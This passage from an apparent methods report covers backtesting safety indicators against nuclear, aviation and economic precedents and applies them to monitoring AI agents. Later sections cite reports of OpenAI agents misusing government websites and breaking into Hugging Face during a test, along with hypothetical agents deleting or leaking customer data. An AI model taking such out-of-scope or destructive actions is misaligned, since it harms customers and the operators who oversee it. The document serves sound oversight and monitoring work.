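An accident that damages a core scores 1, so it outweighs many precursors. For example, if a fleet has run for 500 reactor-years with one such accident and precursors whose scores add up to 0.5, the estimated rate of core damage is 1.5/500, or 3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Without the accident, the estimate is 1 × 10⁻³. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the real study's estimate of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, equivalent to 17 to 45 core damage accidents in 10,000 reactor-years.

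Months before publication, Bernero (1982), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Draft Report*, warned NRC colleagues that the methods were "somewhat controversial" and that people had questioned whether the analysts had calculated the right kind of probability. After publication, Dairyland Power Cooperative, which operated the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin, complained in *Inaccuracies Reported in NUREG/CR-2497* of the "irresponsibility" of the NRC and its contractors. The most detailed reply came in September 1982 from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, which concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high.

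Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a memo from the head of the NRC's research office, explains where the factor of thirty came from:

- The institute extended the years of operation into 1982 without adding the precursors of 1979 to 1982. This enlarged the bottom of the fraction and left the top alone.
- It allowed for the changes that plants had made, or would make, after Three Mile Island and other accidents.
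- It gave operators more credit for improvising when equipment failed, and it objected that the standard diagrams did not match the equipment in real plants.
- It rejected some of the precursors as irrelevant.

The first of these can only be a bias. The second concerns a different question, since Minarick and Kukielka estimated the risk that plants had run in the 1970s and the institute was closer to estimating the risk in 1982. The real disagreement is over the other two, especially how much to trust operators, which cannot be settled by reading event reports.

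| Estimate | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Minarick and Kukielka, 1969–1979 | 17 to 45 |
| The same, after the contractors revised it | 13 to 35 |
| The industry's re-estimate (the original divided by thirty) | about 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Average of the plant risk assessments published by early 1983 | about 3 |
| Precursors of 1980–1981, preliminary estimate | about 2.5 |

Sattison's later history gives single figures of 23 for 1969–1979, inside the original range, and 1.6 for 1980–1981.

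The apparent tenfold fall after 1979 is partly real and partly due to a change in scoring. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, which covers 1980–1981, found about as many precursors per year as before, but with lower scores. Plants had improved their emergency water supplies, and the analysts had begun to give partial credit for an emergency cooling method that the first study had mostly left out. Not all the decreases in failure rates were statistically significant.

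The original estimate was very uncertain because it depended so heavily on one accident. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, observing one gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number. William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge where the analysts worked, asked in his preface whether, in early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected once every 4 years or once every 100. At the lowest rate in the 1982 range, a fleet of 100 reactors would have had about seven core damage accidents in forty years. US commercial plants have had none since 1979, which suggests that the rate in this later period was lower. But Minarick and Kukielka did not offer their estimate as a forecast, so this record cannot show whether they overestimated the risk in the 1970s or whether plants became much safer.

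The check on the risk models was more informative for individual failure rates than for the headline figure. Most of the failure rates that the analysts estimated from event reports were within a factor of ten of those in WASH-1400. Minogue explains that estimates become less reliable further along the accident sequence, which ends in core damage, because they rely less on observation and more on extrapolation. Even some estimates for early steps rested on little evidence, such as the failure rate for the emergency water supply, which came from only eight events.

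The comparison also exposed gaps in the models. Minogue judged that risk analysts could readily have predicted the equipment failures at Three Mile Island, but that they did not model the operators' wrong action well. He thought a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, in which the plant lost instruments and the reactor cooled too fast, arguably belonged to a class of accident that earlier assessments had left out.

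By early 1983, other staff of the company that had done much of the work had reviewed it. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) concluded that the scores were reasonable for ranking events but that nobody should treat the industry-wide total as an absolute estimate. The reviewers trusted the ranking partly because it put Three Mile Island, a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and the Rancho Seco incident among the most serious events, as expected. That is a weak check, because everyone already knew about those three. A later review by Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996), *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, also found the program useful and called for more care in interpreting its results.

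### What the scores offer a backtest

US reactors had no core damage accidents from 2015 to 2024, so testers cannot use accidents to check an indicator over that period. The program supplies 74 reference events instead, about one every seven weeks, with a plant, date and severity for each. Testers can apply severity cut-offs of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ to see whether the indicator does better before more severe events, but only two events in the ten years meet the 10⁻⁴ cut-off.

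If each hit is weighted by its score so that serious events matter more, two of the 74 precursors in these data carry about 65% of the total weight and would decide the outcome. An indicator that fired before the other 72 but missed those two would have a hit rate of 97% by simple count and about 35% by weight. A tester should report the plain count at each cut-off and describe the most serious events one by one.

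The event date of a degraded condition can be months after the condition began. The program's event date for a failed ventilation control in a generator room at Catawba, in South Carolina, is 2 January 2024, but the condition had lasted 274 days. If it ended on that date, it began in early April 2023. An indicator that fired in September would then have detected an existing fault three months before the plant dealt with it, while one that fired in March would have warned of a fault that did not yet exist. Both abilities are useful, but a single lead time measured from the event date would not distinguish them. Several of the 2024 precursors had lasted between three months and a year.

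Scores can also change long after the event. The NRC first linked a generator failure at Sequoyah in Tennessee to a preliminary inspection finding. It later decided that the operator had not been at fault, and analysts then had to do a new calculation, which confirmed a precursor at both reactors. The events of 1982 and 1983 had no scores until 1997. A tester can use late scores to grade a reference event, because judging how serious an old event was may draw on everything now known. But if the indicator under test is itself a count of precursors or a sum of their scores, using late scores would be look-ahead, because staff at the time could not have seen them.

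### What the model leaves out

Minogue's memo ranks the 52 significant precursors of 1969–1979 by severity. The stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977 is 44th. The 50th is a relief valve that stuck open on 29 March 1978 at the Three Mile Island reactor that was damaged in the accident a year later.

The method deserves credit for finding both events among 19,400 reports, although the analysts had some help from hindsight. They began work after the accident, and their selection criteria give a stuck-open relief valve as an example of an unusual event. The ranking put both events below several power failures and faulty pumps, so a tester who kept only the top 20 would have dropped the two that most resembled the accident. They probably ranked low because the model scores an open valve by the pumps and valves still available, and largely leaves out the chance that operators will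 turn down a pump that is needed.

Any indicator validated on the scores can have the same blind spot. Suppose one indicator counts generator failures and another counts the times when control room staff misread the state of the plant. The first will tend to do well, because generators matter heavily in the models and their failures make up many of the precursors. The second will look poor if the events it predicts score low or never reach the list. The test then measures how closely each indicator matches the model, which may differ from how well it warns of accidents.

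An indicator can agree with the score just because both are calculated from the same quantity. For a degraded condition, the score rises in proportion to the number of days the equipment was out of service. An indicator that counts those days will therefore track the score whether or not either is related to accidents.

Short durations also give low scores to some events that a tester would want to include. In June 1980 a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down properly on command. The event scored only about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and missed the list of the most serious sequences, mainly because little time had passed since the shutdown system had last worked. Minogue still considered it a precursor of considerable importance. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the other half of the same cooling system was out for planned maintenance. The plant had neither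 half until he or a colleague reopened the valve four minutes later. NRC inspectors rated the mistake as of very low safety significance, so it is not a precursor, but it would be an excellent reference event for testing an indicator of rushed or confused work in the control room.

From 1990 to 1992, analysts scored 84 precursors and left 149 other potentially significant events unscored because they were impractical to analyse, in some cases for lack of information. Better models later shrank this second group, and in 1997 it was empty. According to Sattison, a risk model may be inadequate if a noteworthy event does not fit anywhere in it. A tester can therefore list the unscored events separately and test the indicator against them too. If the indicator does well on the scored events and badly on the unscored ones, the good result may only reflect what the model and the indicator have in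 common.

The fictional company could build a rough version of the same score for its AI agents. Suppose its engineers believe that the person who confirms deletions wrongly approves 1 in 20, and that restoring the data from backup fails 1 time in 50. An attempted unauthorised deletion would then score 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, and one that happened while the backup was broken would score 0.05. That ordering is sensible, whereas a plain count would treat the two events alike. The estimates are much less certain than a nuclear plant's, because the company has little evidence of how often the confirmation step fails. An agent that leaked a customer's records would also score nothing, because the score is based only on safeguards against deletion.

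## Aviation precursor programs and whether incidents track accidents

Airlines collect far more precursors than nuclear plants do, but few are scored for risk. A pilot's report of a missed altitude, for example, is usually just counted. Airlines and regulators watch these counts because they assume that more incidents mean a higher risk of a crash. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 1980s and have mostly found little support for it.

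### What the programs record

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. The FAA founded it in the 1970s, after the crash of TWA Flight 514. According to *Incident Data and Aviation Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1989), the FAA handed it to NASA because people worried about repercussions from reporting to their regulator. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days.

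The reports are good evidence of how an event happened, because the people involved describe it in their own words, but poor evidence of how often such events happen. Reporting is voluntary, and Oster and Zorn point out that nobody can tell whether the reports are representative. NASA also removes identifying details and gives only the month of an event, so a tester cannot measure a lead time of less than a few weeks.

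Many US airlines run their own employee reporting programs under an FAA scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, the employee may get extra training instead of a penalty, but the scheme excludes deliberate violations and crimes. The airline knows the date and flight for each report and how many flights it operated, so it can calculate a reporting rate. But that rate may rise only because employees have come to trust the program.

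In flight data monitoring, recorders on the aircraft store hundreds of measurements and the airline's software checks every flight against set limits, so the data don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. By 2008, airlines and regulators were spending far more time on computer records than on wreckage (Wilber, 2008, *Avoiding Plane Crashes By Crunching Numbers*).

The main advantage of flight data for a backtest is that they cover uneventful flights, which reports leave out. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* warns that without data on routine successes, safety decisions rest on a small and unrepresentative sample of failures. Flight data show what the aircraft did, but not why.

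### From a recording to an alarm

An approach is unstable when the aircraft comes in too fast, too high, too steeply or not yet set up for landing. Airlines commonly require crews flying in cloud to abandon an approach that is not stable by 1,000 feet above the runway. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, an FAA study, reports that airliners spend about 6% of their flight time in take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing, but about 70% of accidents that destroy the aircraft happen during those phases.

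The software finds the moment of touchdown from a sensor on the landing gear and works backwards to calculate the height above the runway at each second. It then compares the speed, descent rate, flap setting and distance from the correct path with the limits. In a hypothetical example, a flight with a target speed of 140 knots and a limit of 160 passes 1,000 feet at 162 knots and stays above the limit for eight seconds. The airline ignores speeding that lasts less than five seconds, to filter out gusts, so the software records an unstable approach. An analyst then checks whether a sensor was faulty or a steep approach is normal at that airport.

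To turn single events into an indicator, the airline counts them each month. It makes 4,000 approaches a month, of which 120 (3%) are normally unstable. If approaches were independent, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of about 11, and a threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 152. Bad weather and runway works affect many approaches at once, so the real count would vary more, and a threshold of 152 would produce more false alarms than the calculation predicts.

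There is a physical reason to expect a link between unstable approaches and runway overruns. An aircraft that touches down 10% too fast needs about 21% more runway to stop with the same braking, because the distance rises with the square of the speed. One that crosses the start of the runway 50 feet too high on the usual three-degree path will land about 950 feet further along. But an unstable approach does not always lead to an overrun, because the crew may go around, or a long, dry runway may leave enough room to stop despite both errors. The runway left after touchdown, minus the distance needed to stop, would be a closer measure of the danger.

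Suppose one landing in a million ends in an overrun, and 60% of overruns follow an unstable approach, compared with 3% of other landings. The likelihood ratio is high, at 20, but the chance of an overrun after an unstable approach is only about 1 in 50,000. If the share of approaches that are unstable rises from 3% to 4%, the risk of an overrun rises by about 20%, provided each unstable approach stays as dangerous as before. An airline with 4,000 landings a month would expect one overrun every 21 years, so it could not confirm that rise from its own accidents.

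### Pooled data

Airlines share their safety data. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which began in 2007, combines flight data and employee reports from many US airlines with the FAA's own records. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency launched a counterpart, Data4Safety, in 2017. An airline in such a program can compare its rate of unstable approaches with the industry rate, and analysts can look for airports where many airlines have the same problem.

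Pooling data from several airlines gives a tester more accidents and near misses, and far more ordinary flights to compare them with. But airlines set different limits for their alarms, so adding the alarms up would mix different indicators. Analysts have to recalculate every event from the raw recordings with one rule. Airlines also share data on the condition that the program protects their identity. Once the program removes flight numbers and dates, a tester cannot tell which readings came before which accident, so someone inside the program would have to match the records first.

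### Counting near collisions

Oster and Zorn tested whether yearly counts of three kinds of incident rose and fell with midair collisions in the United States. The first was controllers' operational errors, in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The second was pilot deviations, in which a pilot broke a federal aviation rule or strayed into restricted airspace. The third was near midair collisions, which pilots report when they pass within 500 feet of another aircraft or believe there was a danger of collision.

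A correlation of 1 means that two counts moved together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated. The last column of the table, calculated from the number of years, gives how large a correlation must be for chance alone to produce one at least that large, positive or negative, less than 5% of the time.

| Yearly count | Years of data | Correlation with midair collisions | Needed for significance |
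|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers' errors near airports | 8 | −0.03 | 0.71 |
| Controllers' errors en route | 4 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Near collisions reported to ASRS | 7 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Near collisions reported to the FAA | 5 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| The most critical of those FAA reports | 5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Pilot deviations in which aircraft came too close | 3 | 0.94 | 0.997 |

None of these correlations is significant, not even the 0.94, because three points often fall near a line by chance. The yearly number of collisions also changed little, so an indicator had little variation to track. The results therefore do not rule out a useful relationship. The most critical near collisions, in which only luck kept the aircraft apart, tracked collisions more closely than the full set of reports did, as one would expect if severity matters, but five years of data are too few to confirm this.

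The counts had a more basic defect, because they depended on how errors were recorded. Recorded controller errors jumped from 723 in 1983 to 1,888 in 1984, largely because the FAA had installed software that recorded every breach of the en route spacing rules. Controllers, who had previously been able to decide whether to report a breach, called it the "snitch patch". In response, they began to keep aircraft much further apart than the required five miles, and errors fell.

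Between 1984 and 1987, near collisions reported to the FAA rose from 589 to 1,063, while those reported to ASRS fell from 530 to 371. Fewer than 10% of the FAA's reports also appeared in ASRS. A tester who had only one of these databases would have drawn a confident conclusion about the trend that the other contradicted.

The same thing happened with runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. The FAA adopted the international definition in 2008, and the number of events in the mildest categories spiked that year. The fictional company would face this problem if it replaced staff reports of out-of-scope actions with automatic logging. It should run both methods side by side for some months, or restart the backtest from the date of the change.

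Oster and Zorn also object that the relationship between incidents and accidents can change, a problem that better data would not remove. Aviation becomes safer when there are fewer dangerous incidents or when fewer of them end in accidents. Cockpit systems that warn of an approaching aircraft should reduce the share of near collisions that end in collisions, so a hit rate from before airlines installed them may no longer apply.

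### Airlines' incident rates and passenger deaths

Another test compares airlines with each other. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), measured each airline's safety by the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed:

mortality risk = full-loss equivalents ÷ number of flights

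A full-loss equivalent is the share of passengers who died in a crash. A crash that killed everyone aboard counts as 1, and one that killed 20% counts as 0.2, regardless of how full the aircraft was. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also uses this measure.

Barnett and Wang then correlated this risk with the rates of non-fatal events at major US jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. Incidents are the mildest of these events. The FAA classes an event, such as a minor bird strike, as an incident when it involves less damage or injury than an accident.

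| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with mortality risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower mortality, and the relationship was more negative for more serious events. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major US airlines, while mortality risk fell by a factor of three. Barnett and Wang conclude that non-fatal events do not help measure current safety performance, though they think safety professionals should still learn from each one.

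The conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The comparison included only airlines with annual revenue above $1 billion. If there were ten of them, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.34 would run from about −0.8 to +0.4, so the data would be compatible with a moderate positive relationship.

Barnett and Wang show that the mortality figures are also mostly due to chance. From 1987 to 1996, the seven large national airlines that survived to 1996 and others that had closed made 44.7 million flights and had 15 fatal accidents. USAir had more than half of the full-loss equivalents, but if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been an 11% chance that one of them had a share that large. USAir's risk was five times that of the others in this decade and about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. From 1997 to February 2000, USAir had no passenger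 deaths, while American Airlines, which had a perfect domestic record in 1987–1996, had a fatal accident.

If the differences between airlines are mostly luck, no incident rate could have predicted them, however well it measured safety. An airline that averages one fatal accident a decade has a 37% chance of none in any given ten years and a 26% chance of two or more. The comparison therefore does not support incident rates as an indicator of an airline's risk, but it is also weak evidence against them. Newer data would make the test even harder because flying has become safer. Barnett estimates, as quoted by MIT News, that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.4 million in 2018–2022.

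Different reporting habits could also produce a negative correlation. An airline that encourages its staff to report everything would have a high incident rate, and the reporting might make it safer. This explanation applies better to incidents than to serious accidents, which are hard to hide.

The FAA's study on data accessibility covers a wider set of indicators and also finds little or no statistical evidence, for US domestic airlines, that incidents, inspection results or penalties predict accidents. It also suggests why a good indicator might fail to predict them. If an airline corrects the faults that inspectors find, a bad inspection may be followed by safer flying.

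### Factors shared by accidents and incidents

A total incident rate counts bird strikes together with near collisions. A finer comparison uses the factors in each report, such as icing, a communication error or a mechanical fault. In 2008, analysts compared the NTSB's accident records for commercial flights in the United States with four incident databases. They used a program that searches for combinations of factors that are significantly more common in one group than in the other, and ranked the combinations by how much more common they were in accidents.

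If icing appeared in 6% of accidents and 2% of incidents (invented figures), the ratio of the two rates would be 3, and an incident involving icing would deserve more attention than an average one. Someone compiling a list of reference events could use such ratios to decide which incidents most resemble accidents.

The ratio has the form of a likelihood ratio, but it compares accidents with incidents instead of with ordinary flights. If icing were present on 6% of all flights, it would barely raise the risk of an accident, and the comparison would not reveal this. Investigators also examine accidents more thoroughly than incidents, so some factors may look rarer in incidents because nobody looked for them. Like near-crash studies of car drivers, the method tests whether minor and serious events share causes, a narrower question than whether a rise in one warns of the other.

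### The 737 MAX estimate

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A flight control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave a wrong reading of the wing's angle to the airflow. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts the error at 21 degrees.

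About a month later the FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many more crashes the fault would cause. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that TARAM helps the agency decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The Columbian gives that life as 30 to 40 years, while Good Morning America gives about 45.

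Any estimate above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least a mandatory safety order. This estimate was 770 times that threshold. The FAA sent pilots instructions for handling the malfunction and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix, which was expected soon. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed with the same program active, killing 157 people.

The estimate was right that the fault would cause more crashes. But the FAA's head of aviation safety called the Lion Air crash a "one off" in February 2019 and blamed the pilots, according to the House committee.

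The estimate was much less useful as a guide to the next few months. Spread evenly over the fleet's life, 15.4 crashes come to one every two or three years, which would put the chance of at least one between early December and 10 March at roughly 9 to 13%. But Boeing had by then delivered only a few hundred of the thousands of aircraft it expected to sell. If the fleet was a tenth of its eventual average size, and each flight carried the same risk, the chance falls to about 1%. A second crash so soon suggests that the true risk per flight was higher than the estimate implied, although one event cannot prove it.

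The decision to keep flying was based on the assumptions that the fix would arrive quickly and that pilots who had read the instructions would recognise the malfunction and respond in time. Boeing had had evidence against the second assumption since 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", but it did not tell the FAA.

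The Columbian's account also shows how much such estimates can depend on judgement. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, recalled a different TARAM analysis in which he needed the probability that pilots would respond wrongly to a failure. The pilots he asked gave very different answers, and he settled on 1 in 100. If a calculation multiplies by that figure, using 1 in 10 instead raises the predicted number of crashes tenfold. The National Academies found that FAA analysts sometimes varied one input at a time but did not fully account for the combined uncertainty. The National Academies committee recommended independent peer review of such estimates and suggested the NRC's probabilistic risk analysis as a model. The committee could not check the inputs to the MAX estimate because the FAA declined to discuss them.

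The estimate gave a high reading about three months before the second crash, and the response was too weak. The rule set a minimum action for a high reading but left the choice between instructions and grounding to judgement. HSToday reports that the government's inspector general later asked the FAA to document how it makes such decisions. Judging TARAM in general would require all its past estimates, including the high ones where no crash occurred before the fix.

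### Which indicators have a demonstrated link

Route type has the clearest statistical link to passenger deaths in Barnett and Wang's data. Domestic jet flights in rich countries had a mortality risk of about 1 in 8 million. The risk on flights between rich and developing countries was about 1 in 600,000, thirteen times as high, whichever group of countries the airline came from. Many of the differences between types of service were too large for chance to explain. An airline could therefore use its mix of routes as a risk indicator, but the mix would change only when the airline changed its timetable, so it could not warn of deteriorating maintenance or training.

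| Indicator | Evidence from accident records | Engineering argument |
|---|---|---|
| Type of route | Large, statistically significant differences | Some flying environments are harder for every airline |
| An airline's total incident rate | Slightly negative correlation, within chance | Weak, because the total mixes unrelated mechanisms |
| Controllers' errors | Correlation near zero, over four to eight years | Moderate, because a collision requires lost spacing but most errors are minor |
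| Critical near midair collisions | Correlation of 0.71 over five years, within chance | Strong, because only luck prevented a collision |
| Inspection results and penalties | Little or no evidence | Moderate, because poor compliance may weaken several defences |
| Unstable approaches | One airline has too few overruns for a test | Strong, because excess speed and height use up runway |

The National Academies recommend tracking the chain of events in incidents as well as accidents, and acting on the links that recur. This engineering argument for studying incidents does not require incident rates to correlate with accident rates across airlines. It is a good reason to investigate a rise in unstable approaches at one runway, but not a basis for telling the public that an airline with 4% unstable approaches is a third more likely to crash than one with 3%.

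## Reconstructing what the indicator would have shown at the time

Besides a list of dated events, a backtest needs the indicator's values before each event and during quiet periods. Usually nobody recorded those values, because the organisation thought of the indicator later, so the tester has to compute them from old records. Staff may have since corrected, relabelled or deleted some of those records, often because of the accident itself.

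### Computing the old readings

1. **Write the definition.** It covers the metric, the threshold, the data source and the moment when staff would have compiled the figure. The fictional company might choose out-of-scope actions per 10,000 sessions from Monday to Sunday, taken from the agents' log at 9 a.m. the next Monday, with a threshold of 5.
2. **Freeze it.** The tester saves a dated copy before computing anything, because moving the threshold after seeing the readings invites overfitting.
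3. **Date every record twice.** One date is when the action happened. The other is when the record of it took its present form.
4. **Compute each reading** only from records that had taken their present form by the moment of compilation.
5. **Log every gap and substitution**, with the reason for it.

Suppose that an agent wiped a customer's records on a Tuesday. The company's database now contains 35 out-of-scope actions from 50,000 sessions in the week before, or 7 per 10,000. Each database entry has two dates, and the indicator seems to have fired if we use the first date but not if we use the second.

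| Actions in the week before the loss | Count | In the database by Monday, 9 a.m.? |
|---|---|---|
| Logged and labelled at once | 20 | Yes |
| Held on a server that uploaded its log on Thursday | 9 | No |
| Relabelled as out of scope three months later | 6 | No |

On the Monday, staff would have seen 20 actions, or 4 per 10,000, and no warning. The event is a miss.

The best evidence of the second date is a copy made at the time, such as a backup or an emailed weekly report. Without such a copy, the tester can use the database's change history, if there is one. A record with no second date belongs in the log of gaps.

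Missing logs also affect the result. Suppose the list has ten events, logs survive for seven, and the indicator fired before five of those seven. The hit rate is 71%, but across all ten events it would be 50% if the indicator had not fired before any of the other three and 80% if it had fired before all of them. The tester should report the whole range. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) handles gaps strictly in a different kind of record. Every two days, it saves what web search services return about unresolved questions, so that AI forecasters can later be tested on exactly that evidence. It marks late collections as missed and does not try to reconstruct them.

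### How later information gets in

Look-ahead, the use of information that did not exist at the time, usually makes an indicator look better than it would have been, because much of the information gathered after an accident concerns that accident.

Later information often enters a test through corrected records. The energy company Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, after its collapse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many data repositories no longer report the original figures. Testing a warning sign of bankruptcy on those repositories would therefore use numbers that investors did not have at the time.

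Labels can also be added late. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that this emerged from a continuing review of misaligned activity. A count based on the review's labels could include activity that nobody had recognised as misaligned when it happened.

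A threshold can depend on later data even when every record is genuine. Suppose the company's indicator fires in the worst tenth of weeks, and the tester calculates the cut-off from the full two years of data. The cut-off for the first month then depends on the accident and everything after it. The tester should recalculate the cut-off for each date, using only earlier weeks.

The last common problem is that organisations keep logs because an accident occurred. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour, concentrating on 7 to 13 July. That scope is sensible for an investigation, but an indicator tested only on that week could score a hit and never a false alarm. The same limit applies to OpenAI's test of an automatic review system on recorded runs from the incident.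 According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

### What economists found when they compared real-time and revised data

Economists can measure how much look-ahead matters because statistical agencies revise their figures for years, and archives keep many of the earlier editions, or vintages. The St. Louis Fed (2001) compares these real-time data to photographs of a single moment.

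Economists can use data as first published to test the Taylor rule, a formula for the interest rate a central bank should set. In one version the rate, in per cent, is 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustain. Suppose inflation is 3% and the first estimate of the gap is −4%. The rule recommends a rate of 3.5%. If statisticians later revise the gap to zero, the recommendation for the same quarter becomes 5.5%, and a bank that followed the rule appears to have set rates two percentage points too low.

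In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) found that policy recommendations for the US Federal Reserve based on real-time data differed considerably from those based on revised data, and that descriptions of the Fed's past behaviour estimated from revised data were misleading. An earlier version of the paper (Orphanides, 1998) reports that the recommendations were still changing substantially a year after the quarter in question. A tester therefore cannot assume that a record will no longer be revised because it is a few months old.

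The closest parallel to a safety indicator is the credit gap, which is the amount by which a country's ratio of debt to national income exceeds its long-run trend. Banking regulators proposed it as a signal that lending had become excessive and that banks should build up capital before a crisis. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, computed the US gap in three ways:

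- **Real-time:** for each quarter, they used only the vintage of data that existed then. They had 63 vintages.
- **Quasi real-time:** they used the latest, revised data but cut the series off at the quarter in question.
- **Final:** they used the latest data for the whole period, including the quarters that came afterwards.

The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. For most methods of estimating the trend, the quasi real-time and final gaps had opposite signs 25 to 40% of the time. Edge and Meisenzahl set an alarm at the 90th percentile of past gaps, recomputed every quarter. When the quasi real-time gap set off this alarm, the final gap also did so at most 40% of the time and, for some methods, almost never. Many methods raised an alarm between 2001 and 2003 that the final data did not support. If regulators had acted on such an alarm in late 2001, Edge and Meisenzahl estimate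 that US banks would have been between $2.1 billion and $58.8 billion short of the capital requirement, depending on how much extra capital regulators demanded.

Most of the error came from estimating the trend, not from revisions to the underlying data. The estimated trend at any point depends partly on later data. Suppose the fictional company's weekly rate runs 4, 4, 6, 10, 11, and it defines "normal" as the average of nearby weeks. In the third week, staff have only 4, 4 and 6, which average 4.7, so the reading of 6 is above normal. A tester who later averages all five weeks gets 7, so the same reading is below normal. A tester who checks only whether each record is original will miss this look-ahead, because every number in the series is correct.

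Edge and Meisenzahl compared the real-time gap with the final gap, and their results show that a backtest on the final gap would test a different indicator from the one regulators would have had. They did not compare the gap with banking crises, so their results do not show that the real-time gap fails to warn of crises.

Edge and Meisenzahl's method also helps where old vintages are missing. Electronic vintages of the credit data begin only in 1995, so they first checked that real-time and quasi real-time gaps behaved alike over the years when they had both. They then used the quasi real-time gap for the whole period from 1980. A safety tester with a short run of original records and a longer run of corrected ones can do the same.

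### AI systems that no longer exist in the same form

A company that runs AI agents may change the model, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its tools several times a year, and any of these changes can move the indicator. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. The tester should therefore record the model version, prompt and tools behind every reading, and compare the weeks before an event with quiet weeks under the same configuration. If the company changed the model three weeks before the event, there may be too few quiet weeks with the new model to draw a conclusion.

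Companies may also keep only a sample of their logs. If agents take 5 out-of-scope actions per 10,000 sessions, a week of 50,000 sessions would contain about 25. A 1% sample would contain 0.25 of them on average, and if the actions occur independently, about 78% of weekly samples would contain none. An indicator computed from those samples would therefore be zero in most weeks, even though agents were taking out-of-scope actions.

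Uneven sampling distorts the indicator more than even sampling does. If the company keeps 1% of ordinary sessions but every session from the two weeks before an incident, a raw count will jump before every incident. Dividing by the number of sessions kept removes most of the jump, but the readings from ordinary weeks will still be much noisier. To make the two periods comparable, the tester can repeatedly draw 1% samples from the complete logs and check how often the indicator would still have fired.

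### Graders that know the outcome

The fictional company may have kept its transcripts without labelling the actions in them. Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, so the tester will probably ask a language model to decide which actions were out of scope. This can show whether the indicator works with today's grader, but if no comparable grader existed at the time, it cannot show that the company could have had the warning then.

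The grader's training data may also cover the incident. Most evidence on this problem comes from tests of AI forecasters on past events. These tests measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about events that had occurred before the end of their training and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. If this had worked fully, the models would have done no better on these events than on events after their training. The instruction closed only 48% of the difference in performance. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitics, perhaps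 because the press covers elections and wars so heavily. Knowledge of a widely reported AI incident may be similarly hard to suppress. In models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models benefited more from what they knew than the others did.

Even partial knowledge of the outcome distorts a test. If that knowledge moves a model's forecast a share *w* of the way from what it would otherwise have been to the true answer, the squared error falls to (1 − *w*)² of its original value. For an event that happened, a forecast of 40% has a squared error of 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the error by 75%, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derived this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and tested it by training two copies of a model on the same documents, but removing the outcomes for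 one copy. The Brier score of the copy trained with outcomes improved by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64.

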